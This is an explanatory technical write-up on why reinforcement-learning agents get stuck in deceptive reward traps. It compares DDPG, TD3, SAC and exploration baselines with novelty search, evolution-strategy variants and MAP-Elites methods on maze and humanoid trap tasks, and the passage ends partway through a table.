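A learner with a critic can fail even after it has found the reward. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) tests DDPG, TD3's predecessor, on a very simple task. An agent on a line starts at 0, moves by at most 0.1 per step, and gets a reward when it moves left of 0. A random action replaced the policy's choice in 10% of steps, so every episode had at least a 5% chance of success on its first move. Even so, about 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 training steps.

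In every failed run, the policy had settled on moving right at full speed. Random moves to the left kept adding rewarded steps to the training data, so exploration was not the problem. The timing of the first reward mattered more. All runs that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it within 1,600 steps.

Matheron and colleagues traced the failures to a deadlock. Before the agent finds any reward, training the policy against an untrained critic can push it to one extreme, in this case full speed to the right. The critic then learns the value of taking each action and going right afterwards, which is 1 for any action that crosses 0 immediately and 0 for all others. This step function is flat at the policy's current action, so the policy gets no gradient and doesn't change. The critic's predictions therefore stay correct, and it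 stops changing too.

They then replaced the agent's exploratory behaviour with the optimal policy after 20,000 steps, so that all new data came from successful episodes, but the stuck runs did not recover. In practice, a neural network usually smooths the step into a slope, which is why DDPG fails in only 1% of runs although the policy drifts to the right in about half of them. Sometimes the network instead adds a dip between the current action and the rewarded one, which gradient ascent can't cross.

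TD3 uses the same kind of updates, so Matheron and colleagues conclude that it is susceptible too. SAC quickly reached 100% success on this task, as did a version of DDPG that sampled 100 actions and moved the policy towards the one with the highest predicted value.

The analysis assumes a sparse reward and a deterministic simulator. The trap tasks reward the robot at every step, so their critics should not be flat in the same way, and SAC's failures there need another explanation. The test with optimal data is still relevant to these tasks. It shows that a learner may stay stuck even when given recordings of a better route, because its update depends on the critic's slope at the current action.

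### Seven baselines on the trap tasks

Pierrot and colleagues ran TD3, SAC and five more elaborate methods on all three tasks. They ran each method with five seeds, for 1 million steps in Point-Maze and 100 million in each ant task. The table gives the median scores. For comparison, their diversity-seeking method, QD-PG, reached −24 in Point-Maze, −1 in Ant-Maze and 1,540 in Ant-Trap.

| Method | Source of exploration | Point-Maze | Ant-Maze | Ant-Trap |
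|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Action noise | −129 | −35 | 1,131 |
| SAC | Entropy bonus | −126 | −26 | 1,075 |
| CEM-RL | Population, selected by return | −312 | −26 | 977 |
| P3S-TD3 | Population with varied actions | −144 | −60 | 1,173 |
| AGAC | Adversarial network, varied actions | −32 | −43 | 1,113 |
| RND | Bonus for unfamiliar states | −102 | −31 | 1,014 |
| DIAYN | Distinguishable skills, no task reward | −96 | −47 | 949 |

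None of the seven solved either ant task. TD3 quickly followed the reward into the dead ends. SAC's entropy bonus made little difference in Point-Maze and Ant-Trap. In Ant-Maze, SAC got closer to the goal than TD3 did, but it was still stuck, with a score of −26.

CEM-RL combines policy gradient updates with an evolutionary method that samples new policies around the best ones so far. It picks the best policies by return, so when the reward is deceptive, having a population doesn't help because all its members move toward the same trap. CEM-RL's Point-Maze score of −312 is much worse than a stuck policy's and corresponds to an average distance of about 1.6 from the exit over 200 steps.

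P3S-TD3 trains several TD3 learners and constrains their actions to differ. Its Ant-Trap score of 1,173 was the highest of the seven but still in the range of stuck policies, and in Ant-Maze its ants made almost no progress from their starting point. AGAC, the adversarially guided actor-critic, also encourages varied actions. Its median Point-Maze score of −32 was close to the best possible, but the quartiles lay 49 points from the median on average, so some seeds did far worse.

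A simple explanation for the difference between AGAC's results in the two mazes is that varied actions lead directly to varied places in Point-Maze, while in the ant tasks the places depend on how hundreds of sets of joint torques combine. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that AGAC suffered from the larger number of action dimensions, which fits this explanation.

Random network distillation (RND) rewards unfamiliar states directly. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is large in new states and shrinks with repeated visits, so it can serve as a novelty bonus. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes how methods of this kind add the bonus, weighted by λ, to the task reward and maximise the total.

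Pierrot and colleagues write that RND solves Point-Maze, but its median of −102 is far from a good score. Chalumeau and colleagues, who report the same runs, write more cautiously that the bonus helped some seeds explore the whole maze but was too brittle to give high returns on all five seeds.

In Ant-Trap, RND explored the area widely and still scored only 1,014, less than TD3. Changing the reward probably explains part of this. An ant can do well by wandering if λ is large, but a small λ leaves the pull towards the back wall in place. The bonus also fades as states become familiar, so an ant that gets past the trap may lose its incentive to return before it has learned to run well on the other side. In addition, the bonus usually covers the whole state, and most of the ant's 113 inputs describe its joints and contact forces, so flailing in the trap may produce unfamiliar states more easily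 than leaving it.

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") ignores the task reward. It trains a set of skills together with a network that predicts the active skill from the states it visits, and it rewards skills that are easy to identify. Once the network can tell the skills apart, there is no incentive to go farther, even if all of them are still in the first part of the maze. DIAYN scored better than TD3 in Point-Maze but had the lowest score in Ant-Trap, where efficient running matters and DIAYN's objective doesn't reward it.

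Exploration bonuses therefore helped mainly in Point-Maze. None beat SAC in Ant-Maze, and none beat TD3 in Ant-Trap. Five seeds is a small sample. The team that ran these baselines was also presenting a competing method, so better tuning might have improved some of the scores, particularly RND's. Tuning or chance is less likely to explain the failures of TD3 and SAC, because the quartiles for both lie within a few points of medians that are far from a solution.

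### Newer bonuses and a million simulators

Recent theory suggests that poor tuning is not the only problem with exploration bonuses. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy's exploration by how well the experience it gathers can replace the experience other policies would have gathered. They construct a simple environment in which four common types of bonus all favour the wrong behaviour: those for rarely visited states, prediction errors, the agent's influence over its surroundings, and information gained.

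For each type, a learner could maximise its bonus perfectly and still explore less well than it would with another available policy. Viteri and colleagues also give conditions under which existing bonuses do lead to the best exploration, and they construct a new objective that always increases when exploration improves by their criterion. Their result is a mathematical one about a purpose-built environment, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in robot control.

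The other recent development is that simulators on graphics processors can now run PPO in thousands of copies of a task at once. As *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, every copy runs the same current policy. More copies therefore provide more samples from the same distribution of behaviour, and lucky escapes can still be very rare. In the heading example with 5-degree noise, a million copies per update would produce only about one escape in 800 million updates.

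Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that running more environments in parallel can end a plateau. In Kinetix, a varied collection of two-dimensional physics tasks, standard PPO set-ups stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps. With more than a million parallel simulators, PPO kept improving up to a trillion steps.

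The plateaus Beukman and colleagues studied had a different cause from the trap, however. PPO was changing its policy too much in response to noisy estimates, so it bounced around a local optimum without settling into it. On a locomotion task with 512 different robot bodies, learning resumed immediately when they held stalled policies closer to their previous versions during each update. Running more simulators helps in a similar way, because it makes each estimate more accurate and, with the settings they recommend, each policy change smaller.

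For a humanoid in the enclosure, even an accurate gradient estimate points at the back wall or is close to zero, so better estimates would take it to the wall more reliably. There appears to be no published test of massively parallel PPO on Ant-Trap or the humanoid trap, and running many robots at once with wide or slowly drifting noise might get some of them out.

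## Rewarding new behaviour: novelty search with evolution strategies

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, scores a policy by how far its behaviour is from the behaviours already recorded, instead of by its reward. The search uses the reward only to recognise a good policy once it has found one, not to choose which policies to build on.

The original version evolves a population of policies by repeating four steps:

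1. Run each policy for an episode and record its behaviour descriptor.
2. Find the k nearest descriptors in the archive and average the distances to them. This average is the policy's novelty.
3. Select the policies with the highest novelty and mutate them to produce the next population.
4. Add some of the new descriptors to the archive.

If b(θ) is the descriptor of the policy with parameters θ, and S is the set of its k nearest neighbours in the archive A, then

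N(θ, A) = (1/k) · Σ ‖b(θ) − bⱼ‖, summed over the neighbours j in S

Woolley and Stanley describe an archive that accepts a descriptor only if its novelty exceeds a threshold, while other implementations add descriptors at random. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, also count the rest of the current population as possible neighbours.

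### A worked example

Suppose k = 3 and the descriptor is the robot's final position in metres, with forward distance first. The archive holds three early policies that made the robot fall over near the start, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The back wall of the enclosure is 5 metres ahead. Four policies, one after another, make the robot walk into the wall, and the archive records each one.

| Trapped policy | Final position | Distances to the three nearest records | Novelty |
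|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | 4.00, 5.00, 5.10 | 4.70 |
| 2 | (5, 0.3) | 0.30, 4.01, 5.01 | 3.11 |
| 3 | (5, −0.3) | 0.30, 0.60, 4.01 | 1.64 |
| 4 | (5, 0.1) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.23 |

A policy that turns aside and stops at (2, 3) has the early falls as its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3.20 however many robots walk into the wall. The first trapped policy has a higher novelty than this, the second has a lower one, and the fourth has about a fourteenth as much. A reward for forward distance would give each trapped policy 5 and the policy that turns aside only 2.

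Novelty can also provide a slope where the return is flat. In the earlier example of a walker whose only parameter is its heading, every heading within 40 degrees of straight ahead earned the same return. Suppose this walker stops where it first touches the back wall. It then stops 0.88 metres from the centre of the wall with a heading of 10 degrees, and 4.05 metres from the centre with a heading of 39 degrees. If the archive holds k policies that walked straight ahead, these distances are also the novelty scores. The scores rise right up to the edge of the trap, so even a search with 5-degree noise can follow them out of the trap.

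### What novelty search explores

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends. Woolley and Stanley write that each robot had six rangefinders to detect walls and four sensors that gave the rough direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into a turning rate and a speed. The comparison method rewarded robots for finishing closer to the goal, while novelty search used only their final positions.

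Novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations than objective-based search to produce robots that reached the goal. This result held under several changes to the experiment, including a descriptor with more dimensions. On a second task, novelty search evolved controllers that made a simulated two-legged robot walk significantly farther than those from objective-based search.

Lehman and Stanley call novelty search "immune" to deception because it ignores the objective, though they add that it is not a panacea. Ignoring the objective also means that the search gives the goal no more weight than any other new place. Whether it reaches the goal depends on how much of the behaviour space it covers, and how quickly.

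Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argue in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* that novelty search behaves, in the long run, like uniform random search over behaviours. Choosing network parameters at random would instead produce the same simple behaviours again and again, such as standing still, circling or getting stuck in a corner, because many different networks produce each of them. Novelty search stops rewarding these behaviours once its archive contains them.

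A rough calculation shows why uniform coverage of behaviours would be useful. In a unit-square maze, a goal region of radius 0.1 takes up about 3% of the area, so a process that drew final positions uniformly would hit it about once in 32 attempts. However, the theory describes only the limit, and most of the search effort goes into reaching it.

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) measured how many different behaviours a policy's mutated offspring could reach, and how evenly those behaviours were spread, in three simulated environments. Novelty search increased both measures throughout the search. Its populations as a whole soon covered all the reachable outcomes, even when no single policy's offspring could. The other variants they tested concentrated on part of the outcome space. One drove policies to the edges, then favoured those whose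 offspring stayed there. Policies with varied offspring seem valuable for a robot in a trap, because they have more chances of producing a stepping stone.

In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) use small, analytically tractable examples to argue that a key effect of the archive is to counteract biases in exploration. These biases arise when the distance measure suits the task poorly, or when equal changes in parameters produce very unequal changes in behaviour. The archive is commonly said to stop the search from returning to old behaviours, but they object that returning is often desirable and that the archive can make it possible.

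Covering the behaviour space evenly can also be wasteful. Woolley and Stanley let a person pick promising behaviours and start a short novelty search, an optimisation run or an ordinary round of mutation from them. On the same deceptive mazes, this beat unaided novelty search by a factor of three to four, and it was eight to ten times faster in wall-clock time, including the person's time. Novelty search had generated useful stepping stones but had no mechanism for selecting the ones worth pursuing. The choice of descriptor also matters. Gomes and colleagues note that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task.

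### Three ways to combine novelty with an evolution strategy

Lehman and Stanley's experiments used a genetic algorithm and small networks. Conti and colleagues wanted to train networks with over a hundred thousand parameters, so they put novelty into the evolution strategy (ES) described earlier, whose update works with any score in place of the return. Their first algorithm, NS-ES, uses novelty alone:

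θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ N(θ + σεᵢ, A) · εᵢ

Here α is the step size and n is the number of noisy copies. The archive stays fixed during an update. Afterwards the algorithm adds only the descriptor of the updated policy. Adding those of its thousands of noisy copies would make the archive very large and slow the search for neighbours.

NSR-ES adds the reward, with equal weight:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ ½ [ f(θ + σεᵢ) + N(θ + σεᵢ, A) ] · εᵢ

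Return and novelty have different units, so Conti and colleagues rank the copies on each measure and average the two ranks. Four copies of a trapped policy can illustrate this, using the archive from the worked example after three robots have walked into the wall. Ranks run from 0 for the lowest score to 3 for the highest.

| Copy | Final position | Return | Novelty | Return rank | Novelty rank | Average |
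|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the wall | (5, 0.1) | 5.0 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stops just short of it | (4.9, 0.4) | 4.9 | 0.42 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Turns aside | (2, 3) | 2.0 | 3.20 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Falls near the start | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

The copy that turns aside has the highest average, although two others get more reward. Ranking by novelty alone would also put it first, but would put the copy that falls second, ahead of both copies that can walk properly. Including the reward term moves the copy that falls to last place.

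NSRA-ES lets the balance change during training. Its update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ [ w · f(θ + σεᵢ) + (1 − w) · N(θ + σεᵢ, A) ] · εᵢ

The weight w starts at 1, so at first the algorithm follows reward only. If 50 generations (updates) pass without a new best return, w falls by 0.05. A new best return raises it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. The pseudocode in the paper's supplement applies w to novelty and 1 − w to reward. That must be a slip, because the search would then start with novelty only and shift towards reward whenever it stalled, the opposite of what the text describes.

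The schedule lowers w slowly. In the four-copy example, the copy that turns aside scores higher than the one that walks to the wall only when w is below 0.6. Since w starts at 1, this takes nine reductions, or 450 generations without progress.

NSR-ES and NSRA-ES are both coupled searches because they combine reward and novelty in a single update. If the two point in opposite directions, the update is a compromise between them.

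### Five policies and one archive

Any of these algorithms can work with a single policy, rewarding it for behaving differently from its own earlier versions. For the humanoid tasks, Conti and colleagues instead trained five policies that shared one archive, so each was also rewarded for differing from the other four and their earlier versions.

Each generation updates only one of the five policies. The algorithm picks it at random, with a probability equal to its novelty divided by the total novelty of the group. Suppose four policies are still in the enclosure, with novelties of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the fifth has gone round the side and has a novelty of 3. The fifth then has a 75% chance of being picked. As the archive fills up along its route, that chance falls unless it keeps reaching new places.

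Conti and colleagues use an imaginary cross-shaped maze to illustrate the case for a group of policies. The maze's four arms require swimming, climbing, walking on sand and walking on ice. A single agent would have to learn all four skills, and neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Separate policies can each specialise in one arm. The drawback is that the policies share the updates, so over 800 generations each of the five gets 160 on average, compared with 800 for the one policy in plain ES.

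### The humanoid in the enclosure

In their main experiment, Conti and colleagues compared plain ES with the three new algorithms on the humanoid trap task. They ran each algorithm ten times for 800 generations, with 10,000 noisy copies per generation. If each copy runs for one episode, each run takes 8 million episodes. They set k to 10 and used squared distances between final positions, which gives more weight to distant neighbours than the formula above does.

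Every algorithm, including the one that searched for novelty alone, returned the policy with the highest reward found during training. Conti and colleagues averaged that policy's reward over about 30 evaluations, then took the median of the ten runs. They did the same for the humanoid task without an enclosure, where training ran for 600 generations.

| Algorithm | Score used for updates | With the trap: distance | Without the trap: return |
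|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Reward | 5.3 | 8,098.5 |
| NS-ES | Novelty | 16.5 | 6,010.5 |
| NSR-ES | Equal average of both | 31.2 | 6,756.9 |
| NSRA-ES | Adaptive mixture | 37.1 | 7,923.1 |

With the trap in place, ES got stuck in all ten runs. NS-ES got about three times as far, but it made slow progress because much of its exploration went in directions that earned no reward. NSR-ES, which combines novelty with reward, nearly doubled the distance NS-ES reached. NSRA-ES did better still, and its lead over both NS-ES and NSR-ES was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

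NSRA-ES first followed the reward into the enclosure, as ES did, and left only after the growing weight on novelty pushed it out. It could then return to maximising reward. Even if its best return had never improved, the reward weight w could have been reduced at most 16 times in 800 generations, so it could not have fallen below 0.2. The robot therefore escaped even though the reward had some influence throughout.

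Without the trap, the ranking changes. NS-ES scored 26% less than ES and NSR-ES 17% less, both significant differences (p < 0.05). The gap was wider earlier in training, so unneeded exploration would lower scores more in a project with a smaller training budget. NSRA-ES scored only 2% less than ES, a difference that could easily be chance.

NS-ES still learned to walk without using the reward. A humanoid that falls over always ends up near the start, and once the archive covers that area, the only way to be novel is to go farther. The descriptor leaves out energy use and hard impacts, which also affect the return. Conti and colleagues suggest that a descriptor that includes them might close the gap, but they expect it would require even more computation.

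### When the weight changes too slowly

The adaptive mixture looks like the best choice on these two tasks, but it depends on the schedule for w. Conti and colleagues also tested the algorithms on 12 Atari video games, with five runs per game and groups of three policies. The descriptor was the contents of the game's memory at every time step. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. ES learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish without ever coming up, and stalled at a median score of 960. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, so the problem is much like walking round the enclosure.

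NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1,044.5, because selecting for novelty did little to improve its shooting. NSR-ES reached 2,329.7. NSRA-ES finished at 960, the same as ES. Its weight on reward, w, could change only every 50 generations, so the 200 generations of training allowed at most four reductions of 0.05, and w never fell below 0.8. When Conti and colleagues allowed w to change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did about as well as NSR-ES.

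This makes NSRA-ES harder to use than its humanoid results suggest. The right interval depends on the length of the training run and how strongly the reward traps the policy, and a user may know neither on a new task. A shorter interval also has a likely drawback, since it would shift weight to novelty during ordinary pauses in learning. Conti and colleagues set the interval to 50 generations and did not search for better values.

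The benefit of novelty varied widely across the other games. ES had converged prematurely in five of the 12, and NSR-ES had a higher median in all five. The median rose from 367.4 to 2,978.6 in Frostbite, but only from 871.7 to 876.9 in Beam Rider. In Zaxxon, where ES had not got stuck, it scored 9,885, compared with 6,723.3 for NSR-ES and 1,761.9 for NS-ES. All four algorithms scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards.

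### Novelty or numbers?

Unlike plain ES, every algorithm that escaped the enclosure used novelty in its updates and trained five policies instead of one. Conti and colleagues did not test these changes separately, but their plots of final positions suggest that the two worked together. Some policies got stuck in the trap, their recorded positions made that area less novel, and the others explored around it. Once one of them found a way past, the selection rule gave it more of the updates.

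It would also have helped to test NS-ES with a single policy, and five reward-following policies with no novelty. ES got stuck in all ten runs, but ten failures are statistically compatible with an escape rate of up to about 26% per run. At that rate, at least one of five independent policies would escape more than three-quarters of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out that one of the five would escape, although the flat return inside the trap makes an escape rate that high unlikely, and each policy would have had only a fifth of the updates.

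The effect of adding reward to novelty is clearer. NS-ES and NSR-ES both used groups of five policies, the same archive and the same selection rule, so the number of policies can't explain the increase from 16.5 with NS-ES to 31.2 with NSR-ES. Colas and colleagues later tested algorithms from this family in Ant-Maze, where the robot also has to steer.

### Fewer trials with a model of behaviour

Running eight million episodes is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) reduces the number of trials by learning to predict where a policy will end up before running it.

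Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to all the policies tried so far. The model's input is the policy's parameters and its output is the behaviour descriptor. BEACON then draws at random one function g that is consistent with the data, treats it as if it were the truth, and looks for the parameters x that maximise

(1/k) · Σ ‖g(x) − μ(xⱼ)‖

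where the sum runs over the k nearest behaviours on record. The model's smoothed estimate μ(xⱼ) replaces the measured behaviour, so that random measurement errors don't pass for novelty. BEACON runs the chosen policy, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. Where the model is uncertain, the random draws vary widely, which encourages the search to try policies there.

Tang and colleagues tested BEACON in PointMaze-Large, where a policy has 300 steps to steer a ball to a goal. BEACON started with 20 random policies and could then make 80 to 300 more evaluations, depending on the test problem. It was the only method to solve the maze in all 20 repetitions. It beat two evolutionary versions of novelty search, and it also beat expected improvement, a standard method that uses the same kind of model to pursue reward.

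The result shows that those evolutionary methods are inefficient with a few hundred trials, but they normally run for far longer and might still succeed with more. The policy was also linear, with only eight parameters, compared with about 167,000 for the humanoid. The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, although Tang and colleagues used an approximation to extend BEACON to about a thousand evaluations on a different problem.

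They also warn that the model may smooth over abrupt changes in outcome and so miss a small region of unusual behaviour. This could matter for traps because a slight change of heading at the edge of an enclosure may determine whether a robot stops at the wall or walks past it.

### Sharing discoveries between mazes

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* gives a more recent measure of how reliable plain novelty search is. It tests MTNS-CoD, a method that searches two related mazes at once. MTNS-CoD sometimes tries a policy from one search in the other maze, and adjusts how often it does so according to how many of these transfers produce new behaviours. It also uses repulsion, which pushes new policies away from regions of parameter space that either search has recently explored.

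The mazes had two layouts, "standard" and "snake", which was a narrow winding corridor. Each maze was one unit square, and the robot had 250 steps to finish within 0.1 units of the goal. Its network had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Each search ran for 1,000 generations, or about 80,000 episodes per task with the stated settings. The table shows how many of ten runs found a successful route.

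| Pair of tasks | Task | Novelty search | With transfer | With transfer and repulsion | Full MTNS-CoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same maze, different starts | Standard, start A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| | Standard, start B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Same maze, different goals | Snake, goal A | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| | Snake, goal B | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Different mazes | Standard, start B | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
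| | Snake, goal A | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Plain novelty search succeeded in 30 of its 60 runs, and the full method in 59. Ignoring the reward therefore did not guarantee a solution within 80,000 episodes, even in a bounded maze with a small network and a well-matched descriptor.

The individual figures are rough. Two of the tasks appear in two pairs each, and the pairing does not affect plain novelty search, so its results on a repeated task should differ only by chance. In the standard maze from start B, it succeeded in one of ten runs and then in four of ten. Differences of that size elsewhere in the table may therefore mean little, but the overall gap between 30 and 59 is too large to dismiss as chance.

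Most of the improvement over plain novelty search came from transfer, which raised total successes from 30 to 44, and repulsion, which raised them to 58. Adapting the rate of transfer added one more. Repulsion was not tested in a single search, but it doesn't require a second task, because it also pushes policies away from their own search's recent discoveries. Much of the benefit might therefore be available without a second maze.

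The study also tested two quality-diversity methods, MAP-Elites and CMA-ME, which keep the best policy found in each cell of a grid of behaviours. They succeeded in only seven and six of 60 runs, respectively. This may be partly because both measured quality by straight-line distance to the goal, which is deceptive in these mazes.

For tasks with a useful reward, the study extends MTNS-CoD with the adaptive weight from NSRA-ES but adjusts it on a faster schedule. The weight on reward starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.05 after 15 generations without improvement, to a minimum of 0.2. This version learned faster than single-task NSRA-ES on simulated hopping and walking robots, but neither task has a built-in trap.

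## Keeping the best policy of each kind: MAP-Elites with evolution strategies

Novelty search keeps a record of where past policies ended up, but it can build only on the few policies it is currently training. MAP-Elites stores the policies themselves. It divides the behaviour space into cells and keeps the highest-return policy in each, so a policy competes only with others that behave similarly. MAP-Elites is therefore a quality-diversity (QD) method, which searches for a collection of policies that behave differently and are each good for their kind.

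Lehman and Stanley introduced this kind of local competition in 2011. They argued that judging every kind of creature by one standard, such as speed, is like making bacteria compete with badgers, and their method compared each creature with its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the neighbours with fixed cells. A new policy is then compared only with the policy already in its cell, which takes a single lookup to find.

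### One escape, cell by cell

MAP-Elites first runs a batch of random policies and puts each in its cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored policies at random, whatever its return.
2. Make random changes to a copy of its parameters.
3. Run the new policy and record its return and behaviour descriptor.
4. Store the new policy if its cell is empty, or if its return beats that of the policy already there, which it then replaces.

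Suppose a robot earns its forward distance in metres, and an enclosure 3 metres wide has its back wall 5 metres ahead. Each cell is a 3-metre square. The centre column lines up with the enclosure, and the right column lies beside it. A short run might go like this:

| Policy | Parent | Final position | Cell | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random) | (0.5, 0) | 0–3 m, centre | 0.5 | Stored in an empty cell |
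| 2 | 1 | (5, 0.2) | 3–6 m, centre | 5.0 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 3) | 0–3 m, right | 2.0 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 4 | 2 | (4.8, 0) | 3–6 m, centre | 4.8 | Discarded, because policy 2 earns more |
| 5 | 3 | (2.4, 2.8) | 0–3 m, right | 2.4 | Replaces policy 3 |
| 6 | 5 | (4, 3.2) | 3–6 m, right | 4.0 | Stored in an empty cell |
| 7 | 6 | (7, 3.5) | 6–9 m, right | 7.0 | Stored in an empty cell |

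Policy 2 is trapped, but policies 3, 5 and 6 all earn less, so a search that kept only the highest return would discard them. MAP-Elites keeps them because policy 2 is in a different cell, and each is as likely as policy 2 to become a parent. Their descendant, policy 7, is the first to earn more than is possible in the trap.

If one cell covered the first 6 metres and both columns, policies 3, 5 and 6 would compete with policy 2 and lose. Smaller cells avoid this, but the search then picks each stored policy less often because the map holds more of them.

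Mouret and Clune found similar lineages in a real search. They evolved neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" showed an object on both the left and right sides. The map sorted the networks into cells by connection cost and modularity. Most stored networks had parents from nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen networks passed through many regions of the map.

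Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance and used the same number of evaluations. Mouret and Clune think this is because the task is deceptive. The result suggested that searching for many kinds of solution can also find a better single solution, although Mouret and Clune described the paper as a preliminary draft, and recognising patterns is very different from controlling a robot.

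### Why random changes struggle with large networks

In the example, random changes to a walking policy kept producing policies that could walk, which is plausible for a very small network. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, tested MAP-Elites on a wheeled robot in a deceptive maze. The robot's policy had only 30 parameters, and random changes were enough to reach the goal within 200,000 evaluations. The humanoid and ant policies are much larger, with around 100,000 parameters.

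The difficulty can be roughly calculated by assuming that the return is locally linear and noise-free. With 97,000 parameters, a random change is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.003, where 1 is perfect alignment. Trying 10,000 random changes and keeping the best raises the cosine to about 0.012. An ES combines the same 10,000 trials into one weighted sum, which raises it to about 0.3.

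Colas and colleagues compared the two approaches on an ordinary ant task with no trap, where the cells were defined by how much time each foot spent on the ground. MAP-Elites with random changes filled far more cells than the ES versions, but its best policies were poor. The ES versions that optimised return scored about 4,200, roughly level with TD3. When they then disabled some of the ant's joints, the best policy they could find in the random-change map scored about 1,000, no better than standing still.

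They ran the random version only three times, and never on the deceptive tasks. Earlier work had found genetic algorithms uncompetitive with ES on the humanoid, even with 150 times as much simulated experience. The evidence against random changes in the deceptive tasks is therefore indirect, though fairly strong.

Noisy returns increase the number of episodes needed. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) points out that methods that always keep the highest measured return tend to fill their maps with policies that scored well once by luck. To avoid this, Colas and colleagues ran each candidate 30 times before comparing it with the policy in its cell. As a result, the random version could test only 334 new policies for every 10,000 or so episodes.

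### ME-ES: ten updates from a stored policy

ME-ES, the method that Colas and colleagues introduced, replaces the single random change with a short run of ES:

1. Pick a cell and copy its policy.
2. Make ten ES updates to the copy, each based on 10,000 noisy versions of it.
3. After each update, run the updated policy 30 times, average the results, and apply the usual rule for storing it.

The noisy versions never enter the map themselves. Ten updates take 100,300 episodes and offer the map at most ten new policies.

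With so few picks available, ME-ES favours cells with high return or novelty instead of choosing uniformly. When optimising for return, it makes half its picks from the two cells with the highest returns, and the other half from the two best of the five most recently updated cells. When optimising for novelty, it chooses among the five most novel cells in proportion to their novelty. Colas and colleagues also considered favouring cells where the return was improving fastest, but this often selected poor policies, because a robot that walks backwards can easily improve by starting to walk forwards.

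The experiments tested three versions of ME-ES. The return-only version uses every update to increase return, the novelty-only version uses every update to increase novelty, and the alternating version switches between the two. All three use the same storage rule, so even the return-only version keeps a policy with a new behaviour if it happens to produce one.

Alternating ME-ES is a decoupled search, because each update has a single aim. Colas and colleagues compared it with NS-ES and with the coupled searches from the previous section, NSR-ES and NSRA-ES. They also sped up the adaptive schedule in NSRA-ES by starting the weight on reward at 0.5 instead of 1 and letting it change every 20 generations instead of every 50. If the step remained 0.05, the weight could reach zero after 200 generations without progress, instead of 1,000.

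### Opposite failures in two tasks

Each method had five runs on each task. The behaviour descriptor was the robot's final position in both.

| Method | Aim of each update | Deceptive Humanoid | Ant-Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-only ME-ES | Return | Trapped | Trapped at −27 |
| Novelty-only ME-ES | Novelty | Got round the wall, but scored poorly | Escaped |
| NS-ES | Novelty | Got round the wall, but scored poorly | Escaped |
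| Alternating ME-ES | Return or novelty, in turn | High score | Escaped |
| NSR-ES | Equal mixture | High score | Trapped at −27 |
| NSRA-ES | Adaptive mixture | High score | Escaped |

Return-only ME-ES failed on both tasks even though it had a map, which is unsurprising given how few policies it stores. Updates that start near the wall and follow the return mostly produce more policies that end at the wall, so the cells beside it fill only by accident. Even when one does fill, the selection rule still mostly picks cells with higher returns. In the small grid above, by contrast, the stepping stones had the same chance of becoming parents as other cells.

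The novelty-only methods failed on the humanoid task, while NSR-ES failed on the maze. Colas and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the walls around the maze, which limit the space enough that a search for new positions should eventually reach the goal. The humanoid moves on open ground, so a search for new positions has no such guarantee of success there.

Novelty-only ME-ES also filled surprisingly few cells on the humanoid task. Its updates didn't directly encourage efficient walking, and a robot that walks badly can't get far. Colas and colleagues also suggest that it spread its updates across too many policies. NS-ES divides its updates among five policies, while novelty-only ME-ES can choose any policy in the map, so each of its policies improves more slowly.

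NSR-ES fails in the maze for a different reason. Return and novelty reward opposite behaviour there. Suppose four noisy copies of a policy are in the cul-de-sac. The copy that ends nearest the goal has the highest return but the lowest novelty, because the archive is full of similar positions, and the reverse is true of the copy that backs out farthest.

| Copy | Return rank | Novelty rank | Average |
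|---|---|---|---|
| Presses into the dead end | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stops just short of it | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Backs out a little | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
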